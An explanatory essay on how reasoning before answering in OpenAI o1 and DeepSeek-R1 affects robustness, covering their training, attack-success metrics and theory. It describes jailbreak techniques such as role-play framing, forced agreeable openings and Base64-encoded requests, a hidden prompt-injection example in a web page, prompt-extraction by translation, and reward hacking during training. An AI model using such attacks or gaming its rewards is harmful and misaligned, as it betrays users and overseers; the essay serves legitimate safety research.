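# Reasoning before answering in OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and its effect on robustness

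## What it means for a model to reason first, and what robustness means

OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are large language models that write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released an early version called o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both companies used reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to produce this behaviour. Models trained to write a chain of thought before their final answer are called reasoning models, a term that o1 made widely visible, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

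OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1-preview did much better than an earlier model on tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. A few months later, OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reported that many attacks fail more often when the model reasons for longer. Other researchers have since found conditions in which the reasoning stage does not improve, or even weakens, robustness, which is how far a model keeps to its intended behaviour when its input is hostile, misleading or unusual. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount comes from loose use of the words "reasoning" and "robustness".

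### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the network passes the text so far through its layers, in one direction, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The model then draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, describe this as a single wave of propagation for each word. They also point out that because the model re-reads the text each time, the text can serve as an external short-term memory, like a notepad for a person doing sums.

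Suppose a question needs three steps of arithmetic and a model answers it immediately. The model has to do all three steps in the forward pass that produces the first token of the answer. It writes down no intermediate results, so later passes can't read them and find errors. The model can still write a check after its answer, but it has already given the answer, and any mistake stays in the context for everything it writes next. If the model writes out its working first, it can check that working before it answers.

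Language models could reason step by step long before o1. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. When the worked example in the prompt showed only a question and its final answer, the model replied 27. When the example also showed the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. Without any retraining, eight such examples in the prompt more than doubled the scores of the largest models on GSM8K, a standard set of mathematical word problems. Models well below about 100 billion parameters did not benefit, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

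*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a predecessor of chain-of-thought prompting, "scratchpads" for intermediate computation. Chain-of-thought prompting soon became simpler. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the instruction "Let's think step by step" can elicit a chain of thought without any examples.

Wei and colleagues tried variations to find out why writing out steps before the answer helps. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of steps, which gave it extra tokens to compute with but no intermediate results to read back. In another, it wrote the steps after the answer. Both did about as well as writing no steps. So on these problems the gain came from the content of the steps and from their position ahead of the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) offers a deflationary account that fits these results: a longer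 path from prompt to answer has smaller steps, and each one makes the correct answer a little more probable. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

A reasoning trace is the chain of thought from one run, whether or not the user sees it. Inference-time compute is the computation used to answer a prompt rather than to train the model. A reasoning budget is a limit or target for the number of tokens in the trace.

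### System 1 and System 2

People who write about reasoning models often borrow a pair of terms from psychology. Daniel Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, distinguishes the operations of System 1, which are fast, automatic and effortless, from those of System 2, which are slow, serial and deliberately controlled, such as multiplying 17 by 258. He credits the labels to Keith Stanovich and Richard West. He illustrates how the two systems interact with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind for the price of the ball is ten cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is five cents. Of 93 Princeton students, 47 got it wrong, and Kahneman takes this as a sign that System 2 monitors System 1's answers only lightly.

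The labels reached machine learning years before o1. In slides for a 2019 workshop, Yoshua Bengio (2019), in *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning*, marked System 1 as "Current DL", meaning deep learning as it then stood, and System 2 as "Future DL". Hagendorff and colleagues called the language models of 2022 System 1 thinkers "on the surface", and tested them on fresh variants of the bat-and-ball puzzle and similar traps. One version of GPT-3 got 5% right and gave the tempting wrong answer 80% of the time. After the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the prompt, the tempting answers fell to 29% and the correct ones rose to 28%. (The remaining answers were wrong in some other way, so written steps got the model out of the trap more often than they got it to the solution.)

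The comparison to System 1 and System 2 caught on after o1's release. Noam Brown, one of o1's researchers, used it soon afterwards in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. He said that two years of thought would not help anyone name the capital of Bhutan, but that time does help with a Sudoku, because a person can try many possibilities and easily recognise the right one. By February 2025, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) were classifying whole models this way in *From System 1 to System 2*, with ordinary language models under System 1 and o1 and R1 under System 2.

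In a reasoning model, the same network, with the same weights, writes both the trace and the answer one token at a time, so there is no second system. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), which argues against calling such text "thinking", illustrates this with R1's tendency to write "aha" midway through a problem. A person who says "aha" is reporting a mental change that has already happened, but when a model writes it, the next pass through the network differs from the last only in that the context now contains that token. *Position* accepts that intermediate text improves results, but objects to people reading the text as a record of how the model reached them.

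In the interview, Lightman, who helped build o1, said he had doubted that he would ever see a next-token predictor turn back from a mistake. Then a model in training began to write things like "Wait, this is wrong" and try another approach. Training had made that continuation probable without adding a separate supervisor to catch mistakes.

For robustness, the part of the System 2 analogy most likely to mislead is the idea that System 2 monitors System 1. Kahneman describes this as shorthand for a prediction that more people will get the bat-and-ball problem wrong if they are busy memorising a list of words. In a reasoning trace, the same network that would have made the error also generates the check, and it reads the same prompt throughout, including anything an attacker has put there. The network may still catch the error, but this arrangement doesn't guarantee that it will, as a separate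 and better-protected checker might.

The analogy with fast and slow thinking has smaller mismatches too. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) observes that people move between the two modes as a situation demands, while language models do not switch by themselves in the same way. Fast answers can also be good ones. When Hagendorff and colleagues forbade GPT-4 to write any steps, its score on the trick questions fell only from 95% to 88%. The psychological theory is itself disputed. *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* reviews the objection that speed, automaticity and low effort do not reliably occur together, which makes the two-system division look like an oversimplified metaphor for people as well.

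What I think survives is Brown's more modest version, that some tasks reward extra time and others do not.

Spotting a disguised harmful request might be like solving a Sudoku, where a second look helps, or like recalling the capital of Bhutan, where the model either knows the answer or doesn't. Experiments are needed to find out which.

### Four kinds of robustness

Researchers use "robustness" for at least four abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

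One kind of robustness is continuing to refuse under jailbreaks. Suppose a school runs a homework helper that its developer trained not to write essays for pupils. A pupil asks it to play a character in a drama who recites a complete essay on the Tudors. A robust model declines because the result would still be an essay.

Resistance to prompt injection means not following hostile instructions that a third party has put in material the model reads for an honest user. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page with a soup recipe, and the page's small print might include an instruction for any AI system to recommend a certain brand of saucepan instead. The model should summarise the recipe and not mention the saucepans.

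Robustness also includes protecting secrets in the prompt. A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives it standing instructions, which may contain information the user should not learn. For example, a quiz game's instructions might include today's answer. If a player asks the model to translate its instructions into French, a robust model withholds the answer. If the player can read the reasoning trace, the model must keep the answer out of that too.

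The last meaning of robustness is accuracy when the input contains irrelevant or misleading text. Such text can appear without an attacker. If the apple problem also included the statement that the kitchen has 14 pears, or that the cook is fairly sure the answer is 12, the correct answer would still be 9.

These cases differ in what counts as good behaviour, so results on one may not carry over to another. Refusing is the right response to a jailbreak, but it is a failure on the apple problem or when someone wants a summary of the soup recipe. OpenAI's robustness experiments of January 2025 included prompts that seek harmful help, factual questions with hostile instructions in simulated web pages, and arithmetic problems where the attacker tried to make the model output 42. Results on the arithmetic problems are not, by themselves, evidence about how the model handles harmful requests.

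### Counting failures

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Some studies count test scenarios instead of attempts, and the two can give very different figures for the same model.

Attack success rate is not enough to evaluate how a model handles jailbreaks, because a model that refuses every request gets the best possible score, zero. Testers therefore also measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. The invented figures below are for three models that each receive 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 harmless requests.

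| Model | Successful jailbreaks | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which refuses everything | 0 | 0% | 200 | 100% |
| B | 10 | 5% | 60 | 30% |
| C | 16 | 8% | 4 | 2% |

A ranks first and C last on attack success alone, but A is useless, and B gets its three-point lead over C by refusing 56 more harmless requests. For o1-preview, OpenAI reported separate scores for safe responses to harmful prompts and for compliance with harmless prompts that look suspicious.

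The number of attempts matters just as much. If a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, the probability that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. An attacker who can try a hundred times therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success. A report could accurately give the same model's attack success rate as 1% or 63%, depending on whether it allows one attempt or a hundred. In general, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success per attempt.

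Independence is a strong assumption, though. An average of 1% could also mean that one harmful request in a hundred gets through every time while the other 99 never do. The share of requests that ever succeed would then stay at 1%, however many times the attacker repeated them. Real models presumably fall somewhere between these cases, so the success rate over repeated attempts has to be measured directly rather than calculated from a single-attempt figure.

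Finally, robustness results depend on whether the attacker learns between attempts. A static attack uses a fixed set of prompts, often a published collection. This makes models easy to compare, but the prompts may have been written against older systems, and a developer may have trained its model on similar ones. A low attack success rate therefore shows only that those prompts failed. An adaptive attack revises its prompts in response to the model's behaviour, as a determined person would. In OpenAI's experiments, one such attacker was a program built around another language model. Another method optimised "soft tokens", strings of numbers fed directly into the network in place of words. An ordinary user of a chat service cannot do this.

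Adaptive attacks are a harder test, but they make models more difficult to compare, because each model faces different prompts and the result depends on how many queries the attacker could make and how much of the model it could see. Researchers have had little success defending other kinds of machine-learning systems against attacks in general. OpenAI quotes one specialist, Nicholas Carlini, as saying that the field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere."

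## How o1 and R1 were trained and what set them apart

OpenAI published o1's results but kept most of its training method secret. DeepSeek published R1's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and a fairly full description of how it trained the model. Outsiders can therefore often link something R1 does to a particular stage of its training, while for o1 they mostly have to guess.

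### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that it had trained o1's chain of thought with large-scale reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring attempts more probable. It said o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), a safety report from that December, says the training data included public web text, scientific literature, "reasoning data", paywalled material from partner companies and datasets OpenAI made itself. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the reward, the training problems or the size of the model.

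The main technical finding in OpenAI's announcement was that o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each problem. OpenAI plotted accuracy against computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation.

The test in those plots was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-problem exam for strong high-school students. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. (An appendix to the announcement lists GPT-4o at 9.3% for single attempts and 13.4% for the most common of 64, neither of which matches the 12%.) OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum thinking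 time for these scores. o1-preview, the model that people could use that month, scored 44.6% with one attempt.

Users of o1 see a model-written summary of the reasoning trace, not the trace itself. OpenAI hid the trace mainly so that it could monitor the model's reasoning, for example for signs of a plan to manipulate a user. OpenAI argued that such monitoring works only if the model can reason freely in the trace, so the company could not train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. It also did not want to show users a trace without that training. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

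In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that it taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, an approach it calls deliberative alignment. This is in tension with the promise to leave the trace alone, and OpenAI did not explain there how the two are compatible.

### R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its models with a paper describing them, *DeepSeek-R1*. In September, *Nature* published a revised version by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a long supplement. Both versions begin with an experimental model called R1-Zero.

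R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, which is a network trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Developers usually train a base model next with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. According to the supplement, human solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that went into them.

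The training problems were 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 in logic. A short template told the model to reason first and answer second. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

- An accuracy reward, which for a mathematics problem was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the code against test cases. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.
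- A format reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers.

DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such a judge's flaws, a problem known as reward hacking. It also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps but gave that up, partly for the same reason. So apart from the markers, R1-Zero could write anything in its trace that led to a correct answer.

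R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to *DeepSeek-R1*, or to 77.9% according to Guo and colleagues. On the hardest of five levels in another mathematics test, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favour length. The model also began to check its work. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" during training and found five to seven times as many by the end.

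This count is weaker evidence of self-checking than it looks, because longer responses contain more words of every kind and the list included "but" and "however". The model almost never used "wait" early in training and began using it often only after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped. The model did learn to reconsider its answers without examples of how to do so, but the new limit may partly explain why the change looks sudden.

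### How the training update works

DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of *n* outputs, each with its own trace and answer, and the reward rule scores them *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. GRPO then computes an advantage for each output, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

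Here std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. All four have the right format, so the format reward makes no difference. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each of the others. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1875, or 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

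Training then changes the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over the group and over many questions:

min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ) − β*D*

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of output *i* under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the first answer, which has a positive advantage, and lowers it for the tokens in the other three. The clip function removes the incentive to raise the ratio above 1 + ε in one round. The last term, with weight β, penalises the model for its distance *D* from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek kept both restraints loose. In the first stage of reinforcement learning for R1, it set ε to 10, so clipping took effect only above a ratio of 11. For R1-Zero, it set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

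Every token in an output gets the same advantage, because the algorithm can't identify which sentence led to the correct answer. If a correct output contains a mistake followed by a correction, both become more probable. Over hundreds of thousands of outputs, though, behaviors that appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones become more common, presumably including checking one's work.

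If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about accuracy from that group. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has about a 15% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16, so it would learn from that problem only occasionally. When it does, a single correct answer among the 16 has a large advantage, 3.87.

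GRPO avoids two problems with the older and more common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partly written response. According to the supplement, this is especially hard with long chains of thought, since the model may later contradict what it has written so far. PPO also applies a penalty at each token for drifting from the reference model, which may discourage long responses.

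R1-Zero was trained on problems in mathematics, code, science and logic, where declining to answer and answering wrongly both earned an accuracy reward of zero. Rewarding correct answers does not directly teach a model when to refuse, so any effect of this training on how it handles harmful requests is a side effect.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it mixed English and Chinese within a single reasoning trace and followed formatting instructions poorly. DeepSeek therefore built R1 from the same base model in four stages.

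The first stage, which DeepSeek calls the cold start, was supervised fine-tuning on thousands of long chains of thought. DeepSeek took outputs from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, had people rewrite some in a conversational style, and used a language model to rewrite more in the same style. R1's use of "I" in its reasoning seems to come from this stage, since R1-Zero more often used "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek warns in the supplement that the style may "elicit unwarranted trust from users" and that it mostly reflects the company's engineering.

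DeepSeek next trained the model with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, as it had for R1-Zero, but added a reward for keeping the trace in one language. This reward slightly lowered accuracy. For the third stage, DeepSeek returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. Around 600,000 were reasoning examples that the second-stage model had written, filtered for correctness. The rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks.

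The fourth stage was a second round of reinforcement learning, and the only stage that rewarded harmlessness. DeepSeek continued to reward correctness on reasoning problems. For general requests, it used two reward models, which are networks trained to score responses. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer. The safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored both the reasoning trace and the answer.

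Guo and colleagues report scores after each training stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another model to pick the better of two responses.

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold start | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
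| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 ended up only slightly better than R1-Zero at AIME. Most of the extra work went into making it a usable assistant.

Safety training was a short part of this work. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general requests and preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because it had seen that longer training against such rewards leads to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek used 12,000 questions to train harmlessness and 66,000 to train helpfulness.

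R1 did worse than DeepSeek's ordinary chat model on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to R1 refusing to answer some questions after safety training. R1 scored 63.7%, and DeepSeek estimates that it could have scored over 70% without that training.

### Differences that matter for robustness

| | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Hidden, with a summary for users | Visible |
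| Weights | Closed | Open |
| Published account of safety training | General description, few quantities | Stages, reward models and data sizes |
| Filter outside the model | Moderation models | A review system on DeepSeek's own service only |
| Smaller versions | o1-mini, closed | Six distilled models, open |

OpenAI and DeepSeek made opposite choices about training the reasoning trace. OpenAI said it would not train o1's trace to comply with policy, so that the trace would stay informative. DeepSeek penalised harmful content in R1's trace, which makes sense if users can read it, since a dangerous instruction in a visible trace has already reached the user. But if OpenAI is right, the penalty may have taught R1 to keep its trace looking harmless, which would make the trace less useful as a warning. A visible trace can also help an attacker, who can see which part of a prompt moved the model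 towards refusing.

R1's open weights let researchers run experiments they cannot run on o1. They can cut a reasoning trace short, replace it with another, or look at the network's internal activity while it reasons. Anyone can also fine-tune the model and remove its safety training, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

DeepSeek's own service runs R1 with a safety filter that the downloadable model lacks. The filter compares each user message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a set of safety rules, and the service can then withdraw the response. Two accurate studies of R1 can therefore report different attack success rates if one tested the service and the other tested the downloaded model. Outsiders can test o1 only through OpenAI's service.

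OpenAI also described training o1 to rank its instructions, with OpenAI's system messages first, then those of the developer who builds a product on o1, then the user's. OpenAI collected examples of conflicts between these messages and trained o1 to follow the higher-ranking one. This should help protect secrets in a developer's instructions from users who try to override those instructions, but it does little to help o1 judge whether a request is harmful when no instructions conflict.

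The distilled models are easy to confuse with R1, partly because of their names. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning six open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on the same 800,000 examples it used for R1's third stage, without any reinforcement learning. They range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The model that wrote the reasoning examples had not yet been through the harmlessness stage, so the distilled models learned R1's style of reasoning without the safety training that came last. Any caution they have comes from the general examples and from the models they started as. They are convenient for experiments because they are small enough to run cheaply, but a weakness in a distilled model may be absent from R1.

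### Whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning skill

Distillation worked surprisingly well compared with applying reinforcement learning directly. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. The distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. This fits the disputed view that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method used to train R1-Zero, only brings out reasoning skill the base model already has and doesn't add new skill.

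Researchers often test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a base model can match the trained one given enough attempts, training may only have made correct answers more frequent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) takes this view. In its experiments, the base models could already generate the reasoning that the trained models used, and the range of problems the models could solve often shrank as training continued. Distillation, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns from the teacher model.

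DeepSeek's explanation is fairly close to this. Guo and colleagues write of unlocking potential that base models already have, and they say in the supplement that DeepSeek-V3-Base had a good deal of worked reasoning in its training text. So although R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning, it started from a model trained on many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages in the training text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include them.

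*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training. The model also lost the ability to solve other problems, which the paper attributes to training for too long, and these losses hid the gains in the overall score. But 256 failures do not show that the base model lacked the skill, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would still fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

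*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that could reconcile much of this evidence. A long solution works only if every step does, so the chance of success falls exponentially with length. If a problem has 50 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves it about once in 200 attempts. If its accuracy on each step rises to 99%, it solves the problem about 60% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step. On this account, part of the dispute is about what counts as a new skill.

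Studies of the networks' internals have not settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training mostly strengthened reasoning-related features that the base model already had, but that 13 others emerged during training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent arithmetic errors and concluded that training had changed their outputs without reshaping those representations. The two papers measured different things, so both could be right. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on the task. Training makes the base model more consistent on tasks where it already succeeds, and may add something new on tasks near the edge of its ability.

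Training can also make a model lose solutions that it used to find occasionally, even as its average score rises. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that a single reward for correct outcomes treats three goals as one: keeping rare but useful solutions, making good ones more reliable, and finding new ones.

If training brings out skills a model already has, that is a reason to expect only modest gains in robustness. A model trained on mathematics may work through requests more consistently, including suspicious ones. Its knowledge of which requests are harmful and how to respond to them would still have to come from earlier training or from separate safety training.

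### Adjustable reasoning effort

R1 adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. It uses fewer than 100 tokens on 1 + 1. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions it averaged 8,793 tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. This makes it hard to infer the effect of thinking time from R1's traces, because longer traces usually come from harder problems.

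Many later reasoning models let the user, or the developer who builds on them, set how much the model reasons before answering. OpenAI's API has levels such as low, medium and high. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, accepted a reasoning budget in tokens and could also answer without extended reasoning. Researchers can therefore give the same model the same prompt at several settings and compare the results. Because a model's attack success rate can vary with the setting, even on the same prompts, researchers have to report which setting they used. An attacker with direct access to the API can choose the setting.

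## Theoretical reasons to expect help or harm

There are three main arguments that reasoning before answering should make a model more robust, and three that it should make the model less robust. All six can be correct because each applies only to some models and attacks.

### Extra steps of computation

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer can process the whole text in parallel, but an operation that needs the result of an earlier one must happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent operations a model can carry out in sequence when it answers immediately.

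Suppose five numbered cups stand in a row and a prompt lists a long series of swaps. A model that writes down the new order after every swap has to work out only one swap at a time. A model that answers immediately has to combine the whole list inside its layers. It can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but the number of rounds still grows with the logarithm of the list's length, while its number of layers is fixed.

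Mathematicians don't know whether a cleverer shortcut exists. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, and NC¹ is the class that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Nearly all theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they differ, no transformer that answers immediately can track five objects through sequences of rearrangements of every length. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses this problem to show that such a model also can't follow a long chain of links to its end.

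*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved similar results for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving sets of linear equations, both using remainders after division by a prime so that there are finitely many numbers. On the same assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹, any model with a fixed number of layers that answers immediately fails on long enough inputs, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. If the model writes out its working in ordinary mathematical notation, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations, with no extra width for longer inputs. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so the "effective depth" of the computation grows with the length of the working.

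*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much computational power a transformer gains from chains of thought of different lengths. The limits in the table rest on standard but unproved assumptions.

| Tokens of working, for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ | Fails on the cups if the list is long |
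| About log *n* | At most slightly more | Still can't tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can | Solves the cups |
| About *n*² | Anything an ordinary computer model can do in *n*² steps | Finds whether the route exists |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Decides whether a set of if-then rules is consistent |

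The if-then rules most closely resemble safety policies. A policy might classify a question about drug doses as professional if the developer's instructions mention a clinic, and require a full answer to any professional question unless the question mentions a minor. To apply this policy, a model has to use the conclusion of the first rule as a condition of the second.

But these results are about what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. The negative results carry over to trained models, since training can't produce a network that does the impossible, but the positive results don't, because, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, they don't imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps well. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that most of the theory is still about what is possible rather than what is learnable.

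Some newer work on learning is discouraging. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) considers models that must learn methods that work on inputs of any length. With a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking positions in the text, these models can learn only problems in TC⁰, even with a chain of thought. A vocabulary that grows with the input removes this limit. Feng and colleagues trained small transformers with a chain of thought that handled inputs somewhat longer than their training examples, while models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. The two findings are compatible because handling moderately longer inputs is easier than handling inputs of every length.

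By this argument, reasoning should improve robustness only where telling an attack from a legitimate request takes many dependent steps. Most policies are short and current networks have dozens of layers, so a model can probably recognize a plainly worded harmful request without reasoning first.

### Decoding first and judging afterwards

A second argument starts from an account of why jailbreaks work. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced them to two weaknesses in how developers trained the chat models of that time. (Alexander Wei is a different researcher from Jason Wei, who led the work on chain-of-thought prompting.)

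One weakness is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. For example, the prompt can require the answer to begin with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal almost never comes after such an opening. On 32 harmful prompts, this attack got GPT-4 to give an on-topic answer 22% of the time, compared with 6% when the required opening was "Hello!".

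The other is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general abilities from far more varied text than developers use for safety training, so it can understand kinds of requests that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues encoded the 32 prompts in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and asked for encoded answers. GPT-4 complied with 34% and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 38%, compared with 3% and 0% for the unaltered prompts. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports newer support for this explanation from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

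Wei (2024) argued in *Paradigms and Robustness* that a model answering a Base64-encoded request immediately has to decode it, follow the instruction and think about safety all at once, but can do these one at a time if it reasons first. In his simplest version, the model drafts a response, considers whether the draft is unsafe, and replaces it with a refusal if so. Wei had joined OpenAI's o1 team by October 2024, so he had a stake in the approach he was recommending.

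A reasoning trace also adds a plain-language version of a Base64 request, which looks much more like the examples in safety training. This benefit is different from extra depth, because each group of four Base64 characters decodes separately. Decoding therefore doesn't take a long chain of steps, and GPT-4 managed it without writing any out. The trace also helps against attacks that prescribe the answer's opening words, because the model can settle on a refusal before it starts its answer.

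The argument assumes that the model will stop to judge the request after decoding it, and that a habit of refusing harmful messages from users extends to harmful text in its own reasoning trace. The ability to reason guarantees neither. Competing objectives also remain, since the same training that taught the model to follow instructions readily shapes what it writes in the trace. As Wei conceded, reasoning doesn't settle cases where the safety policy is ambiguous.

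### The four conditions

OpenAI's paper on inference-time compute and robustness from January 2025 is more explicit about where thinking can help. It lists four conditions for safe behaviour under attack:

1. The model can separate its context into parts, so that it can tell instructions from data and a developer's instructions from a user's.
2. A safety specification exists, meaning written rules about what to allow and how to resolve conflicts.
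3. The model knows the specification, either because it is in the prompt or from training.
4. The model can apply the specification to particular cases, including ones unlike those in its training.

OpenAI claims that more thinking helps only with the fourth condition, and even then imperfectly. It compares the model to a judge and the specification to the law. More time helps a judge make fewer mistakes in applying a law, but it does not fix a badly written law.

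All four conditions are necessary, so the first three limit how much more thinking can help. If, hypothetically, they held for 70% of the attacks a model meets, unlimited thinking could not make it succeed reliably against more than 70%. Ambiguous rules lower this limit. For example, the homework helper must not write essays for pupils, but if a pupil asks for a sample introduction to compare with her own, it is unclear whether the rule covers a single paragraph. More thinking won't help the model here because there is no correct answer to find. An attacker who can rephrase requests will look for such cases, and OpenAI found that its automated attacker did so by removing the obvious signs of bad intent.

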